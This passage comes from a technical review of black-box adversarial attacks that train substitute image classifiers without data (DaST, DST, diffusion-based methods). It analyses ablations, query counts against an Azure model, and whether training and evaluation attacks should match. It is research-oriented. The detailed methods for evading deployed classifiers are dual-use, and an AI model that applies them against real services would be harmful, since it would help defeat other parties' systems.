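*L*_rec and *L*_div are the reconstruction and diversity losses. The function *c* is DaST's generator loss with the weight of the label-control term raised from 0.2 to 1.

The first half of *c*(*x̂* + δ) falls when the perturbed image makes the models disagree. The second half falls when the attack on the substitute fails, so that the substitute still assigns the perturbed image to the requested class. The generator therefore also learns to make images that are hard to push across the substitute's decision boundary. Wang and colleagues do not test the generator's adversarial term separately from the substitute's, so it is unclear whether the generator's term helps.

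### How much did the training attack add?

Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured success with PGD as the evaluation attack. The results below are for probability access.

| Version | MNIST, non-targeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-100, non-targeted | CIFAR-100, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 29.42% | 26.29% | 8.27% | 3.27% |
| + class-dependent layers | 49.18% | 44.48% | 21.38% | 10.47% |
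| + reconstruction | 55.21% | 51.87% | 26.31% | 11.83% |
| + diversity between classes | 62.82% | 54.01% | 31.27% | 14.89% |
| + adversarial substitute training | 66.31% | 59.29% | 35.48% | 17.23% |

The three changes to the generator raised non-targeted success on MNIST by 33.4 points, and the last step, the training attack, added another 3.5. The training attack helped in every case, adding between 1.4 and 3.5 points with label access, but the generator's better images helped far more.

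Even this modest gain may not come from the attack. Perturbing each image doubles the number of queries per round, and the ablation has no version that uses the same number of queries for more generated images or for random perturbations. The ablation also added components in a fixed order, with the training attack last, so the attack's effect on a weaker generator is unknown.

In a second table, which compares FGSM and PGD as training attacks, Wang and colleagues give a targeted success rate of 39.29% on MNIST for what appears to be the same setup as the 59.29% above. One of the figures must be wrong. If the lower one is right, the training attack reduced targeted success by nearly 15 points.

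A later study by some of the same researchers casts doubt on the method's overall advantage. In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported that their method had higher success than DaST in all 18 comparisons with probability access. *DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) repeated those comparisons with a ResNet-34 as the substitute throughout, and the 2021 method did better in only 10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, both studies used a ResNet-34 substitute against a ResNet-50 target. The 2021 study reported targeted success of 19.37% for its method and 13.92% for DaST, while *DST* reported 17.48% and 20.37%. If rankings can reverse between two runs with the same substitute and target models, a gain of three or four points from the training attack is hard to trust.

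### A generator that does not compete with the substitute

In 2022, Zhang, Li and colleagues argued in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* that the problem was the contest between the generator and the substitute. When they trained DaST, the losses of both networks swung sharply, the substitute's accuracy stayed near 10%, and its attack success gradually fell. They also tested DFME, a data-free method that estimates the target's gradient. Its substitute's loss soon dropped to near zero, but the substitute did not improve. They interpreted this as a collapse in which the generator kept making images the substitute had already learned.

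To fix this, they give the two networks separate goals. The generator only has to make images that the substitute assigns to randomly chosen classes. To spread these classes evenly over each batch, they maximise the entropy of the substitute's average prediction. They also soften the requested labels slightly so that the images within a class vary more. Training the generator doesn't involve the target, so it uses no queries. In each round, the attacker trains a new generator briefly, saves its images and then has the target label them.

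The substitute trains on the saved images with unequal weights. With the default settings, and *f* and *g* again standing for the target's and substitute's labels, the loss on each image is

*d*(*x̂*) · (1 + [*f*(*x̂*) ≠ *g*(*x̂*)] + [*f*(*x̂* + δ) = *g*(*x̂* + δ)])

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. An image counts more if the two models label it differently, and it also counts more if they agree on its PGD example *x̂* + δ.

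PGD is therefore used differently here than in Wang and colleagues' method. The substitute never trains on the perturbed image. The target labels that image, which takes a query, but the label is used only to set the weight of the unperturbed image.

Zhang and colleagues give extra weight to images on which the substitute and the target agree. This is also surprising, because the valuable adversarial example in the two-pixel case was the one on which the models disagreed, since it exposed a misplaced boundary. They reason that the two boundaries are already close where the models agree, so training on such images keeps the substitute moving in the right direction. They do not compare this with training directly on the target's outputs for the perturbed images, which the attacker has already obtained.

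Removing the PGD term lowered success from 77.13% to 74.06% on SVHN, from 99.26% to 97.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.36% to 90.12% on CIFAR-100. These drops are similar to the gains Wang and colleagues reported. Removing the entropy term lowered success slightly more on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and by about the same amount on CIFAR-100.

The largest improvement was in the number of queries. On the Azure model, BIM examples reached 100% non-targeted success after 9,200 queries. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 0.46% of the queries DaST used, which is correct for probability access, where DaST used 2 million. For label access, where it used 20 million, the figure is 0.046%. However, when they ran DaST with label access and only 10,000 queries, BIM already reached 74.16% success, so most of the 20 million queries went towards the last 24 percentage points.

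On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report 98.0% non-targeted success with label access after 60,000 queries, although the substitute's accuracy was only 61.9%. DFME needed about 4 million queries for a similar success rate. But *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* reports only 55.43% success for Zhang and colleagues' method using BIM, with label access, 150,000 queries and the same perturbation limit of 8/255 that they had used. Neither paper explains the gap. The method still did much better than DFME (19.54%) and DaST (11.94%) in that test.

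### Boundary images without an attack

Sun, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (2022), studied which generated images train the substitute best. They favor images that belong to the requested class but lie close to another class, a property they call inter-class similarity. They object to Wang and colleagues' approach of pushing classes apart, because images far from any boundary reveal little about how the target decides.

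To produce such images, they use the margin *u* − *v* from Carlini-Wagner, with the requested class in place of *y*. Their generator minimises the absolute value of the average margin, which draws the images towards the substitute's decision boundary. A label-control term keeps the images on the correct side. Another loss spreads each class's images along its boundaries with all the other classes, so that they do not cluster near just one.

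This method uses the margin to train the generator. It is not a training attack, because no algorithm perturbs a finished image, but the result should be similar, since both approaches supply queries near the substitute's boundary. Both also have the limitation described in the previous section, that the substitute's boundary may be some distance from the target's.

The method is not strictly data-free either, because the attacker has 4,000 real images. These are mostly unrelated to the target's task, such as photographs of birds or scenes for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A third network, the discriminator, compares the generated images with these real ones, as in an ordinary GAN. This restricts the generator to more natural-looking images.

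Sun and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with label access, again with PGD as the evaluation attack. A generator with only the label-control term gave a non-targeted success rate of 10.16%. Adding the unrelated photographs raised this to 24.73%. Adding one of the two boundary losses raised it further to 46.26% or 50.20%, depending on the loss, and adding both raised it to 75.00%. Together, the boundary losses added about 50 percentage points, far more than PGD added in Wang and colleagues' ablation.

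That contrast suggests that an attacker can get the benefit of boundary queries without a training attack. It does not prove that the generator is a better source of those queries, because Sun and colleagues never add an attack to their own method. Their comparisons with DaST and with Wang and colleagues are also uneven, because they copied the competing results from the 2021 paper and neither of those methods had access to real photographs.

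### Changing the substitute

The substitute's architecture can matter as much as its training images. In Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the success rate of non-targeted BIM attacks ranged from 31.70% to 93.13% across three substitute architectures. An attacker who can't inspect the target doesn't know in advance which architecture to use.

Wang, Qian and colleagues therefore let the architecture change during training. DST starts from a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to the previous block's output. A small gate at each block controls whether that block runs. The trained substitute skips more blocks when the target is simple.

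DST also changes the substitute's training loss. For a batch of images, the attacker computes the distance between every pair of the target's outputs, and does the same for the substitute. The loss penalises differences between the two sets of distances, as well as differences between the two models' outputs on individual images. If the target gives similar outputs for two images and a very different output for a third, the substitute should do the same. The generator maximises the same loss that the substitute minimises, with no label-control term. Like DaST, DST uses no training attack.

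Their ablation shows how much ordinary training choices matter. The target was an MNIST classifier with probability access. Replacing squared error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, raised non-targeted PGD success from 30.82% to 48.99%. Matching the pairwise distances raised it to 59.32%, and matching the gates raised it to 70.48%. Changing the loss function takes one line of code and added 18 percentage points, about five times what adversarial substitute training added on MNIST in Wang and colleagues' study.

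For the Azure model, Wang, Qian and colleagues report 9 million training queries for DST, 15 million for the 2021 method with its training attack, 20 million for DaST and 30 million for MAZE, with success rates between 92% and 95%. The DaST figure is questionable because these rates are for probability access, and Zhou and colleagues had reported 2 million queries for DaST in that setting. If 2 million is correct, DaST needs fewer queries than DST.

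### Images from diffusion models

All the generators described so far start with random weights, so their first images are noise. The attacker uses thousands of queries before the images resemble anything the target can recognise, which Thesia and Suthar (2026) call the cold-start problem in *DiMEx*. The initial burst of noise may also reveal the attack. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, avoid this because companies have already trained them on huge image collections. Stable Diffusion, the one these studies use, can generate a recognisable dog for the first query.

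High-quality images can still be poor queries. In *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with class names and got ordinary photographs, but also drawings, landscapes, close-ups and text. For some classes, the target model recognised fewer than 10% of the images.

To solve this, they keep only images on which the target's answer is stable. They add a little random noise to each image and query the target with both versions. If the target returns only labels, they keep the image when the label does not change; if it returns probabilities, they keep the image when those barely change. They then vary and combine the kept images' latent codes, the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion works, and use the results to guide the generation of more images.

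Shao and colleagues describe the kept images as likely members of the target's training set, because a model is usually more stable on images it was trained on. But Stable Diffusion generated these images, so the test can at most find ones that resemble the training data. It selects images that lie well inside a class according to the target. A training attack would do the opposite, and the method doesn't use one. They still report higher attack success than GAN-based methods with fewer queries, and higher success than with the target's own training data. This fits the INVERSENET result in the previous section.

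*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* criticises this selection for the number of queries it takes, and omits it. The attacker generates 200,000 images with prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They first train the substitute on these images, using the class in the prompt as the label, which requires no queries. Then they fine-tune it on the target's outputs for a subset of the images. Neither stage uses a training attack.

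The CIFAR-10 substitute was already 80.6% accurate before any queries, a point below the figure for 5,000 queries in the previous section (the paper gives that figure as 87% elsewhere). Most of the substitute's accuracy therefore comes from the diffusion model. The attacker must also know the names of the target's classes, which DaST does not require.

Transfer depended more on whether the target returned labels or probabilities. With 150,000 queries, non-targeted BIM succeeded 70.79% of the time with label access and 98.68% with probability access. During the first phase, before the target had labelled anything, the success rate rose quickly over the first five passes through the data and then gradually declined, while the substitute's accuracy kept improving. An attacker who trained for accuracy would therefore start the second phase with a substitute whose attacks transferred less well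 than they had earlier in training.

DiMEx uses a diffusion model to search directly for the target's decision boundary. It looks for latent codes whose images give the target's output high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread across classes. Because the target has no usable gradient, DiMEx uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next code to try. To keep the search manageable, it varies only a few numbers and maps them to a full latent code with a fixed random matrix. It then samples slightly different codes around each one and has the target label all the resulting images.

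This addresses two weaknesses of the boundary argument from the previous section. The search follows the target's uncertainty, so it doesn't depend on where the substitute's boundary is. The cloud also gives labels on several sides of a point, which can reveal the slope of the boundary there. DiMEx doesn't run an attack algorithm on the substitute, so it has no training attack in the sense used here.

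Thesia and Suthar report 52.1% agreement on SVHN after 2,000 queries, more than 16 points above the GAN-based methods. They do not measure transfer. They assume that the target returns only its top label, but their search relies on entropy, which is always zero for a single label, so the search as defined needs probabilities.

In a search of this kind, each query depends on the previous answers, so the images drift in a consistent direction, unlike an ordinary customer's. Thesia and Suthar propose a defence that looks for this drift in the target's internal activations and checks whether the target's output on each image matches those of several smaller models. They report that it cuts the attack's success rate to 21.6%.

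## Must the training attack match the evaluation attack?

By default, Wang and colleagues used PGD both to make training queries and to craft the final examples. They also tested using different attacks for the two steps. No later study appears to have varied both.

Using the same algorithm for training and evaluation may make the attack more effective, an idea called the matching hypothesis. FGSM pushes pixels to the edge of their allowed range, while Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 stops at the substitute's decision boundary. A substitute trained on the target's outputs at FGSM points should therefore copy the target best at points of that kind, which is where an FGSM evaluation attack ends. Matching could also have the opposite effect, because the substitute learns to resist the FGSM examples that the target resists, which could make FGSM less effective on the finished substitute.

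The two-pixel models show how easily another effect can be mistaken for matching. Suppose the attacker trains the substitute for one step on a single query, as before, then runs both attacks from (1, 1) on the updated substitute.

| Training query | Updated substitute | FGSM ends at | Target's score | Carlini-Wagner (κ = 0) ends at | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: (0.4, 0.4), label B | 2.84*a* + 0.84*b* − 2.40 | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.5 | (0.59, 0.88) | 0.83 |
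| Carlini-Wagner: (0.4, 0.8), label A | 3.2*a* + 1.4*b* − 1.5 | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.5 | (0.19, 0.64) | −0.44 |

Carlini-Wagner fools the target only after Carlini-Wagner training because that training produced the query (0.4, 0.8), which exposed an error in the substitute. The query would have moved the boundary in the same way if another algorithm had produced it, so the success doesn't depend on using the same algorithm for training and evaluation. FGSM succeeds after either kind of training. Convincing evidence of a matching effect would require each attack to do better after training with that same attack.

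### The grid

Wang and colleagues attacked an AlexNet image classifier trained on MNIST. They trained a substitute with three convolutional layers on generated images and copies of those images perturbed with either FGSM or PGD. They then ran four evaluation attacks on the finished substitute. Like Zhou and colleagues, they did not count images that the target already got wrong or already assigned to the chosen class.

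The table gives the attack success rates. Each mean is the unweighted average of the four entries above it and does not appear in the paper.

| Goal and evaluation attack | Probability access, FGSM training | Probability access, PGD training | Label access, FGSM training | Label access, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted FGSM | 70.26% | 57.35% | 36.29% | 33.10% |
| Non-targeted BIM | 66.38% | 68.45% | 36.97% | 29.58% |
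| Non-targeted PGD | 62.63% | 66.31% | 33.72% | 31.74% |
| Non-targeted Carlini-Wagner | 49.92% | 46.93% | 20.91% | 22.02% |
| **Non-targeted mean** | 62.30% | 59.76% | 31.97% | 29.11% |
| Targeted FGSM | 50.82% | 29.48% | 27.38% | 19.25% |
| Targeted BIM | 67.29% | 44.82% | 32.33% | 18.14% |
| Targeted PGD | 52.77% | 39.29% | 33.39% | 25.56% |
| Targeted Carlini-Wagner | 49.38% | 28.57% | 20.39% | 19.66% |
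| **Targeted mean** | 55.07% | 35.54% | 28.37% | 20.65% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training attack "hardly affects the final attacking results" and that an attacker need not use the same algorithm for training and evaluation.

The first claim fits the non-targeted means, which differ by less than 3 points for both access types, but not the targeted results as printed. In the targeted results, FGSM training beats PGD training with all four evaluation attacks and both access types, and the means differ by 19.5 points with probability access and 7.7 with label access. FGSM training does better in 13 of the 16 targeted and non-targeted comparisons. If PGD's extra steps made better training queries, PGD training should do better in most of them.

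### Does each attack do better after its own training?

When the attacker can see the target model's output probabilities and the attack is non-targeted, matching the training attack to the evaluation attack seems to help. In evaluation, FGSM does 12.91 points better after FGSM training, and PGD does 3.68 points better after PGD training. BIM, the attack most similar to PGD, also does slightly better after PGD training.

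The pattern disappears with label access, where PGD evaluation does 1.98 points better after FGSM training and BIM evaluation does 7.39 points better. In the targeted case, with both access types, PGD evaluation does better after FGSM training.

FGSM training could still help FGSM evaluation more than it helps PGD evaluation. One way to check is to compare the average of the two matched pairs (FGSM with FGSM, PGD with PGD) with the average of the two mixed pairs. This cancels any general advantage of one training attack or one evaluation attack.

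| Access and goal | Matched pairs | Mixed pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, non-targeted | 68.29% | 59.99% | 8.30 |
| Label, non-targeted | 34.02% | 33.41% | 0.61 |
| Probability, targeted | 45.06% | 41.13% | 3.93 |
| Label, targeted | 26.47% | 26.32% | 0.15 |

Matched pairs perform better every time, but an attacker with label access loses almost nothing by using different attacks for training and evaluation. The second half of Wang and colleagues' conclusion is therefore better supported than the first. For a targeted attack, the printed figures favour FGSM training whichever evaluation attack is used.

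### An entry with two values

The grid lists 39.29% for targeted PGD after PGD training with probability access, which conflicts with the 59.29% in both the paper's ablation and its main comparison. The preprint by Wang and colleagues, posted in April 2021, has only one listed version, so it doesn't provide a corrected figure.

Correcting this one entry to 59.29% raises the targeted mean for PGD training from 35.54% to 40.54%. That is still 14.5 points below the mean for FGSM training, so even the corrected results do not support the claim that the training attack hardly matters.

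The error may affect more than one entry, though. Wang and colleagues reran the 2021 method for *DST* with a ResNet-34 substitute and included an AlexNet target on MNIST with probability access. They did not state which attack they used in training, though the 2021 method used PGD by default.

| Evaluation attack | Non-targeted, 2021 grid (PGD training) | Non-targeted, *DST* | Targeted, 2021 grid (PGD training) | Targeted, *DST* |
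|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.35% | 62.48% | 29.48% | 57.84% |
| BIM | 68.45% | 76.70% | 44.82% | 71.90% |
| PGD | 66.31% | 68.29% | 39.29% | 62.20% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 46.93% | 69.33% | 28.57% | 52.11% |

The non-targeted rates for FGSM, BIM and PGD rose by only 2 to 8 points in the second study, while all four targeted rates rose by 23 to 28. The new substitute may have helped targeted attacks more than non-targeted ones. However, the 2021 paper also reports 59.29% for targeted PGD with the original small substitute, which is already close to the 62.20% in *DST*.

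A simpler explanation is that all four targeted entries in this column are about 20 points too low. Adding 20 to each would raise the mean for PGD training to 55.54%, almost the same as the 55.07% for FGSM training. This would remove the largest gap in the grid, and Wang and colleagues' conclusion would fit their probability-access results. This is only a guess, but the possibility makes the 19.5-point gap weak evidence that FGSM training is better. It does not affect the matching calculation, because shifting the whole column changes the matched and mixed averages equally.

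The label-access results don't have this problem. The paper reports 25.56% throughout for targeted PGD after PGD training, and FGSM training still leads by 7.7 points on average.

The FGSM column also shows targeted BIM succeeding slightly more often than non-targeted BIM with probability access (67.29% versus 66.38%). This is odd because forcing one chosen class is normally much harder than causing any error.

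### How much could be chance?

Wang and colleagues ran each test five times and report only the averages. It is unclear whether they trained a new substitute each time or only repeated the final attack.

Juuti and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such results can vary. When they replicated Papernot and colleagues' attack on MNIST with ten different sets of seed images, non-targeted BIM succeeded 57.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If Wang and colleagues' substitutes varied as much, and each entry averages five independently trained substitutes, the difference between two entries has a standard error of 7.1 × √(2/5), or about 4.5 points. Differences below about 9 points could easily be due to chance, and every non-targeted difference except FGSM's 12.91 points is that small.

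If each column comes from one substitute, the standard error is 7.1 × √2, or about 10 points, and even a difference of 20 points is borderline. The four evaluation attacks in a column probably ran on the same substitutes. A substitute that was unusually good by chance would raise all four entries, so FGSM training's eight wins out of eight in the targeted case amount to far fewer than eight independent results.

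The grid also covers only one data set, one target and two training attacks. Wang and colleagues never used Carlini-Wagner for training, so the grid has no matched pair for it. Their formulation of the training attack allows either goal, but they don't state which one they used for each half of the grid. The perturbation limit was 8, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255. That is about a tenth of the ε = 0.3 common in earlier MNIST experiments, and larger limits might give a different pattern.

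### Studies that vary one attack at a time

Other studies fill in single rows or columns of such a grid. Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, always evaluated with FGSM but made training queries with six different attacks. Each run started from 100 real images and doubled the number of queries each round, and the target returned only labels. If matching the two attacks mattered most, training with FGSM should have worked best.

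The next table gives the share of FGSM examples that the target misclassified, calculated from the target's reported accuracy. This share includes images the target misclassifies even without an attack, which are under 1% on MNIST and up to about 9% on CIFAR-10. "Gradient value" is a variant of FGSM that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

| Data set and queries | FGSM | BIM | Gradient value | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Saliency map |
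|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 54.7% | 55.8% | 54.2% | 57.4% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| MNIST, 1,600 | 77.5% | 75.7% | 82.2% | 87.6% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| MNIST, 6,400 | 87.1% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| MNIST, 25,600 | 93.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 43.6% | 46.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 6,400 | 60.4% | 61.4% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
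| CIFAR-10, 25,600 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 67.4% | 74.2% | 66.2% | 63.2% |

On MNIST, training with Carlini-Wagner beats training with FGSM, the matched attack, by about 6 points at 1,600 and 6,400 queries, and the gap then shrinks to 1 point. FGSM training comes first in only one of the eight rounds of synthetic queries on MNIST, and in none on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues say that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner reliably cross the substitute's boundary, whereas a fixed FGSM step may stop short of it. In CloudLeak, Yu and colleagues also found Carlini-Wagner queries better than PGD queries, but they measured accuracy rather than transfer, the measure used here.

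The rows with 100 queries show how noisy the comparison is, because no training attack has run at that point and the six columns differ only by chance. They span 3 points on MNIST, where each figure averages ten runs, and 12 points on CIFAR-10, where each averages five. DeepFool led FGSM on CIFAR-10 by 11 points before either attack had run and by 8 points at the end, so the training attack may have contributed nothing to its lead. The MNIST result is more convincing because Carlini-Wagner and FGSM started level.

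The similar results for FGSM and BIM may also be less informative than they seem. Li and colleagues list a limit of 0.2 and α = 10 for BIM. If α is the step size, as in their formula, clipping reduces BIM's first step to the same change that their FGSM makes.

Juuti and colleagues instead trained substitutes on FGSM-style queries and compared evaluation attacks at the same L∞ limit. In the non-targeted case, the matched attack, FGSM, succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for BIM and 40.6% for a version of BIM with momentum. In the targeted case, the figures were 8.3%, 12.2% and 17.0%, respectively. Any benefit from matching was therefore too small to offset FGSM's weakness as an evaluation attack in these tests.

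Their comparison of query generators, which always used BIM for the final attack, also shows no consistent effect from matching the two attacks. Switching from FGSM to BIM queries lowered transfer in some cases and raised it in others.

The two attacks could match in their goals, targeted or non-targeted, as well as in their algorithms. Aiming queries at random classes improved targeted transfer on digits, which fits the idea that matching goals helps. But the BIM version of those queries improved non-targeted transfer about as much, so the gain was not specific to targeted attacks.

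A table in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* resembles the missing grid. It compares copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on different kinds of queries, including PGD examples, and tests each copy against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. But it measures how well each copy resists these attacks, not whether examples crafted on the copy fool the target.

### A surrogate built around one attack

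Matching has a clearer rationale when the attacker optimises the surrogate for a particular attack. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, start with several source models that the attacker already has, and never query the target. They choose the surrogate's weights θ to solve

maximise Σᵢ *L*(*F*ᵢ(*A*(*M*_θ, *x*, *y*)), *y*), averaged over the training images

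Here *A*(*M*_θ, *x*, *y*) is the adversarial example that an attack produces on the surrogate *M*_θ, and the *F*ᵢ are the source models. The surrogate only needs gradients that lead the attack to examples that fool the source models. It doesn't have to classify images correctly or imitate any other model.

Training by gradient descent requires differentiating through the attack, but the sign function in PGD prevents this because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Qin and colleagues therefore train with a smoother approximation of PGD and evaluate with ordinary PGD. They tested the method on five undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, limiting perturbations to 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale and counting only images that each target classified correctly before the attack.

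Averaged over the five targets, non-targeted success was 94.0% after training with the smooth version of L∞ PGD, 86.6% with L2 PGD and 84.8% with L1 PGD. The evaluation attack also used an L∞ limit, so the higher success could come from matching the training attack to it. Without results from L1 and L2 evaluation attacks, it could equally be that the smooth version trains better surrogates in general.

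Making the training attack more like the evaluation attack did not always help. When Qin and colleagues increased the weight of the sign term in their approximation from 0.01 to 0.05, average success fell to 89.1%. With ten evaluation steps, training with seven steps worked best. Training with nine or eleven tended to give worse results, probably because differentiating through so many steps is hard. With seven training steps, more evaluation steps clearly raised success.

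So the training and evaluation attacks don't need to match exactly even here, where the training objective contains the attack. The link between them is even weaker in adversarial substitute training, because the attack only selects the training inputs.

### An experiment that would settle it

The gap in the literature exists partly because researchers tend to study model copying and transfer separately. Research on copying models compares ways of choosing queries but usually measures accuracy or agreement. *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, tabulates 44 papers, of which only a handful use adversarial examples as queries. Their later review leaves out work that addresses only transfer, because the purpose and evaluation of that work differ too much. Research on transfer tends to keep the training attack fixed and compare evaluation attacks, as *DST* does.

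A full test would train substitutes separately with FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, then evaluate each one with all four attacks. Mądry and colleagues used a similar crossed design for another purpose. They used true labels to train CIFAR-10 networks on natural images, FGSM examples or PGD examples, then tested how FGSM and PGD examples transferred between the networks.

Two controls would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of extra queries. In one, the target labels additional unperturbed images, with the same total number of queries. In the other, it labels images with random perturbations of the same size as the attack's. The way the attacker selects queries should also stay fixed, because it can matter more than the attack. On MNIST, Li and colleagues needed more than 10,000 queries to reduce the target's accuracy on adversarial examples to 10% with Papernot and colleagues'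 method, but 600 with Carlini-Wagner queries chosen for uncertainty and diversity.

Carlini-Wagner has no fixed perturbation budget, so researchers could either choose κ separately for each substitute to make the average L2 change equal PGD's, or restrict every evaluation attack to the same budget. They should also report whether the training attack was targeted or untargeted, and ideally test both.

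The results could then be compared with a simple model:

success(*i*, *j*) = μ + *t*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ + *m* · [*i* = *j*] + noise

Here μ is the overall average, *t*ᵢ is the effect of training attack *i*, *e*ⱼ is the effect of evaluation attack *j*, and the bracket is 1 when *i* and *j* are the same algorithm and 0 otherwise. Under the matching hypothesis, *m* should be positive. As a further check, training with either BIM or PGD should help evaluation with the other nearly as much as an exact match would.

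The comparison needs several trained substitutes per training attack, because running more attacks on the same substitute does not average out the randomness in its training. With a standard deviation of 7.1 points across substitutes, about 8 substitutes per training attack give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two training attacks at the usual 5% significance level. A 5-point difference takes about 32. Detecting *m* may take fewer, because random variation that affects all evaluation attacks on a substitute equally cancels out when they are compared.

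The researchers would train 96 substitutes per data set, with 8 for each combination of the six training conditions (four attacks and two controls) and two access types. They would need at least MNIST and a harder set such as CIFAR-10, with several target architectures for each.

Measuring how often the substitute and target agree on adversarial examples from each attack could also test the proposed mechanism directly. If matching works because the substitute copies the target's outputs at FGSM-like points, FGSM training should raise agreement more on FGSM examples than on PGD examples. If it raises both equally, any advantage of matched pairs must have another cause.

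## Once the substitute is trained, which attack transfers best?

On small images, BIM has the best transfer record of the four attacks. On large photographs, FGSM often beats it, and newer variants of BIM beat both. But most studies let some attacks change the image more than others, which can determine the ranking.

### Four attacks on the same substitutes

Zhou and colleagues ran all four attacks on each of their DaST substitutes. Their MNIST target had four convolutional layers, and their CIFAR-10 target was a VGG-16. The table gives non-targeted success rates with probability access, counting only images the target originally classified correctly. The average L2 perturbation size is in brackets.

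| Data set and substitute | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 62.61% (4.38) | 94.86% (4.85) | 45.31% (3.99) | 30.61% (2.89) |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 56.21% (4.45) | 92.47% (4.84) | 43.62% (3.99) | 24.34% (2.75) |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 69.76% (5.41) | 96.36% (4.81) | 53.99% (3.99) | 27.35% (2.74) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 6.87% (1.54) | 93.13% (1.18) | 56.14% (1.08) | 56.80% (1.64) |
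| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17.97% (1.54) | 31.70% (1.54) | 10.04% (1.11) | 11.54% (1.64) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 39.63% (1.54) | 59.71% (1.18) | 29.10% (1.10) | 13.52% (0.74) |

The five-layer row comes from the paper's table comparing access types. The table comparing architectures lists 23.80% (2.99) for Carlini-Wagner on the same substitute, which is probably a copying error because it is identical to the targeted result in the access-type table. The tables also give different values for targeted FGSM, 20.45% in the access-type table and 23.93% in the architecture table. The gains quoted in the paper's text fit 27.35% and 23.93%.

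BIM transfers best in every row. In three rows it beats FGSM with a smaller perturbation, so perturbation size can't explain its lead there. Its lead over PGD is harder to interpret. As usually defined, the two attacks differ only in PGD's random start, which seems unlikely to explain the 42-point gap on the five-layer substitute. PGD's perturbations were also about a sixth smaller. Zhou and colleagues do not report the step sizes or the number of steps, but PGD may have had too few steps to move every pixel to its limit.

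The VGG-13 row is the strangest. FGSM changed the images by as much as it did on the other CIFAR-10 substitutes, so its single step must have gone in a poor direction. Yet targeted FGSM, normally the harder attack, succeeded 18.27% of the time on the same substitute.

Carlini-Wagner usually makes the smallest changes on MNIST and has the lowest success rate there. It had the highest success rate in one group of tests, the targeted attacks from ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With probability access, it reached 26.53% against 20.22% for BIM, but its perturbations were also larger, averaging 1.98 against BIM's 1.18. Larger perturbations do not guarantee success, though. Carlini-Wagner's non-targeted perturbations averaged 1.64 on both VGG-13 and ResNet-18, but its success rate was 56.80% on VGG-13 and 11.54% on ResNet-18.

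### Can extra steps overfit the substitute?

BIM's lead over FGSM contrasts with the finding in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) that one-step examples transferred better than iterative ones. Kurakin et al. crafted examples on each of four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on the other three. None of the four was trained on another's outputs, so they were ready-made surrogates rather than trained substitutes.

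The size of the advantage depends on which examples are counted. The table shows averages over the 12 pairs of different models, calculated from the rounded rates in the paper. The last column shows a version of BIM that targets the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. All three attacks used ε = 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Examples counted | FGSM | BIM | BIM, least likely class |
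|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled the surrogate | 54% | 39% | 12% |
| All | 51% | 46% | 31% |

FGSM leads BIM by 15 points in the first row, which counts only examples that fool the surrogate, but by about 5 in the second, which counts all examples. One reason is that BIM fools the surrogate on more images, some of them presumably harder, and these count toward its transfer rate in the first row. The second row instead understates the differences between attacks, because it includes photographs that the target gets wrong without any attack, roughly a fifth of the total.

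Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks might overfit the substitute's particular weights, but did not test this. The one-pixel substitute from earlier, with the score |*a* − 0.65| − 0.15, shows how that could happen. If the target's score is *a* − 0.5, both models predict A at *a* = 1. Starting there, BIM with steps of 0.1 ends up alternating between 0.7 and 0.6, where the substitute predicts B but the target still predicts A. FGSM with ε = 0.6 moves *a* straight to 0.4, where the target predicts B but the substitute predicts A again.

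A result from Zhou and colleagues fits this explanation. They also attacked two digit classifiers using a baseline network trained on MNIST without querying either target. On their own four-layer target, BIM succeeded 85.70% of the time and FGSM 59.72%. On the weaker Azure classifier, FGSM did better, succeeding 77.96% of the time compared with 66.25% for BIM. Each attack's average perturbation was almost the same in both tests, so BIM's extra steps seem to have helped against a target similar to the baseline network and hurt against a different one.

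BIM also beat FGSM when Zhou and colleagues used a baseline network that had learned only from ordinary training data. This rules out the explanation that BIM did well in the DaST table because a substitute trained on the target's answers is an unusually close copy.

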